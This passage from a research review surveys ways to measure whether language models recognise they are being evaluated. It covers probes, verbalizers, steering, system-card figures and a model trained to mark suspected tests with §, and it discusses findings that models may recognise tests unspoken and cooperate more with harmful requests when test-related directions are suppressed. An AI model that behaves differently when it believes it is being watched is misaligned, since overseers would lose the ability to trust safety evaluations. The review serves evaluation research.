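A reader that detected only the format of a test could pass two of these checks, because tests and real conversations differ in format and the rewriting changed the format too. The steering check is harder to explain this way. But if the verbalizer read activations that still contained the added direction, it may just have described what the researchers had added.

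The researchers conclude that the measure responds to recognition but isn't calibrated, so a flagged share of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the figure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate belief.

### What labelled probes report

The early probes for evaluation awareness were differences of means. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 of them, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training datasets. One example pair consists of the same question, whether the model is undergoing an evaluation, answered yes in one version and no in the other. For each dataset, the researchers kept the layer that best separated test prompts from real user requests in a standard collection. They compared these probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length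 or special tokens.

The labels in such work record where a prompt came from or how it is presented, not whether the model recognised a test. A probe can therefore score well by detecting the prompt's source, even if the model treats the prompt as an ordinary request.

In Devbunova's experiment, the probe that misclassified reformatted user requests as tests was responding to their rigid layout rather than to formal language, since its output hardly changed when the requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone. Neither this probe nor a later one, trained on all four combinations of format and label, classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. The model may not have recognised those prompts as tests, or the later probe may have learned something narrower than recognition, and the labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

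Wording also affects comparisons between models. Noël tried 36 pairs of wordings. With one pair, scores rose with model size (a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of size), but with another, which differed only in its description of ordinary use, they fell (−0.82). The trend was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within the range Noël found.

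Heidari and colleagues compared probe results from six open models with how often the models' outputs mentioned being tested. They built each probe from 16 pairs of short sentences, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At its best layer, each model's probe distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real user requests with an AUC above 0.7. But under the strict judge, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the benchmark showed no awareness of being tested.

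Across individual prompts, the probe's score and the judge's score were almost unrelated. Their correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was lower than that for random directions. Their mutual information was below about 0.06 bits. This is weaker evidence that the scores are unrelated than it seems, because the judge's scores hardly varied. For one model, 99.8% of them were zero, so their entropy, which limits the mutual information any probe could have with them, was only about 0.02 bits. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, so a probe for telling tests from real use had little to distinguish.

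Moving the activations towards the test side of the direction raised the judge's average score in three of the four steered models. The maximum increase ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points across those three models, on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth model gave irregular results. The direction can therefore influence whether a model writes about being tested, even though a prompt's score along the direction doesn't predict whether the model will.

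Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports all three kinds of estimate on the same automated safety tests. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, the researchers applied a verbalizer at the start of each model turn. They classed 7.6% of turns as aware, mostly without any mention of testing in the text, and another 9.4% as ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, they found seven aware turns. The result again depends on the unit counted, since 28.7% of conversations in the tests showed some unspoken awareness.

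The labelled probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer. The researchers present four cases in which the verbalizer reported awareness and the probe's score was in its top 5%, and this agreement made them more confident about those cases. But if the verbalizer flagged 7% of turns and the two methods were unrelated, both would still flag 0.35% of turns by chance.

Interventions give some evidence about whether a model uses what it represents. When researchers suppressed directions related to testing in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. In June 2026, Anthropic still described evaluation awareness in a newer model, Mythos 5, as significant and not always put into words.

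### A model that marks its recognition

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth by training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a fictional series of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen learned to do this but discussed it at length in its reasoning, so the researchers trained it further on examples from which another model had removed all reasoning about tests and the symbol. The finished model usually reasons without mentioning a test and then either adds § to its answer or doesn't.

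How often the model adds the symbol depends strongly on what it is told about its situation. When the prompt only identified it as one of the fictional models, it added § to 5% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the prompt also said that an evaluation was under way, the rate was 94%. When the prompt said that no evaluation was under way, the rate was below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tested this.

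Still, § is an imperfect label. When the model wasn't told whether it was being evaluated, § appeared on nearly all multiple-choice knowledge questions but on few safety tests. Its appearance correlated with the original model remarking that a question looked like a test item, but not with the original model suspecting the user's intentions. In tests where the model acts as an agent with tools, the rate stayed at or below about 6% even when the model was told that it was being evaluated. A missing § therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise a test.

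The researchers then asked whether detectors could predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model produced it. They built every detector on the original model, so none could have learned what § means. Besides ten linear probes, they tried the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. These are their AUCs just before the model begins to reason:

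| Detector | Real conversations (WildChat) | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | Harmful requests with test cues (EvalAwareBench) | Agent tasks with test hints (Triggers) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Probe from the 16 sentence pairs | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Best Jacobian Lens score | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best activation oracle score | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

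No detector did well on all four datasets. The figures for the puzzles are the least informative, because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts § by itself with an AUC of 0.97. On the same puzzles, the AUC of the probe from the sentence pairs, which Heidari and colleagues also used, fell from 0.93 to 0.43 when the researchers read the probe at the start of the reasoning instead. The rows labelled "best" somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers picked them from ten probes, 22 lens scores and 18 oracle scores by their results on these datasets. With the oracle's special training switched off, the best of the same 18 scores had a median of 0.58, so the training added at most about 0.05.

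The model may not yet have recognised the test when the detectors read its activations, but reading the probes later in the reasoning mostly didn't help. The extra training may also have changed how the model represents a test, which would make detectors built on the original model less accurate.

### Conclusions from each pair

On the destructive coding test, the model never mentioned being tested, but the verbalizer flagged 16% of transcripts, compared with 4% in real coding. This is reasonable evidence that counting mentions misses some recognition. But Q isn't necessarily between 0% and 16%, because the verbalizer can miss recognition, as it did on the blackmail test, and can also add its own inference. Subtracting the 4% wouldn't produce a bound either, because nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on the tests.

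The rate at which a model mentions being tested and a labelled probe's score can't form an interval, because the first is a share of outputs and the second is an AUC. Together they show that a probe can distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of models that rarely write about being tested. Before concluding that those models recognise the tests without saying so, a researcher would have to rule out that the probe's result comes from differences in format or wording.

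The verbalizer and the probe agreed only weakly on Mythos Preview, so either at least one of them is a poor measure of recognition or they measure different things. A transcript that both flag is worth reading closely, but the number of such transcripts isn't an estimate of Q.

Only the comparison with § tests detectors against a label for each response. It supports the conclusion that a low score from a probe, the lens or an oracle is not good evidence that a model has failed to recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues did not test a natural language autoencoder. Training one on the original Qwen model and applying it to the version that writes § would show how often the autoencoder misses marked recognition, and how often it reports recognition where there is no mark.
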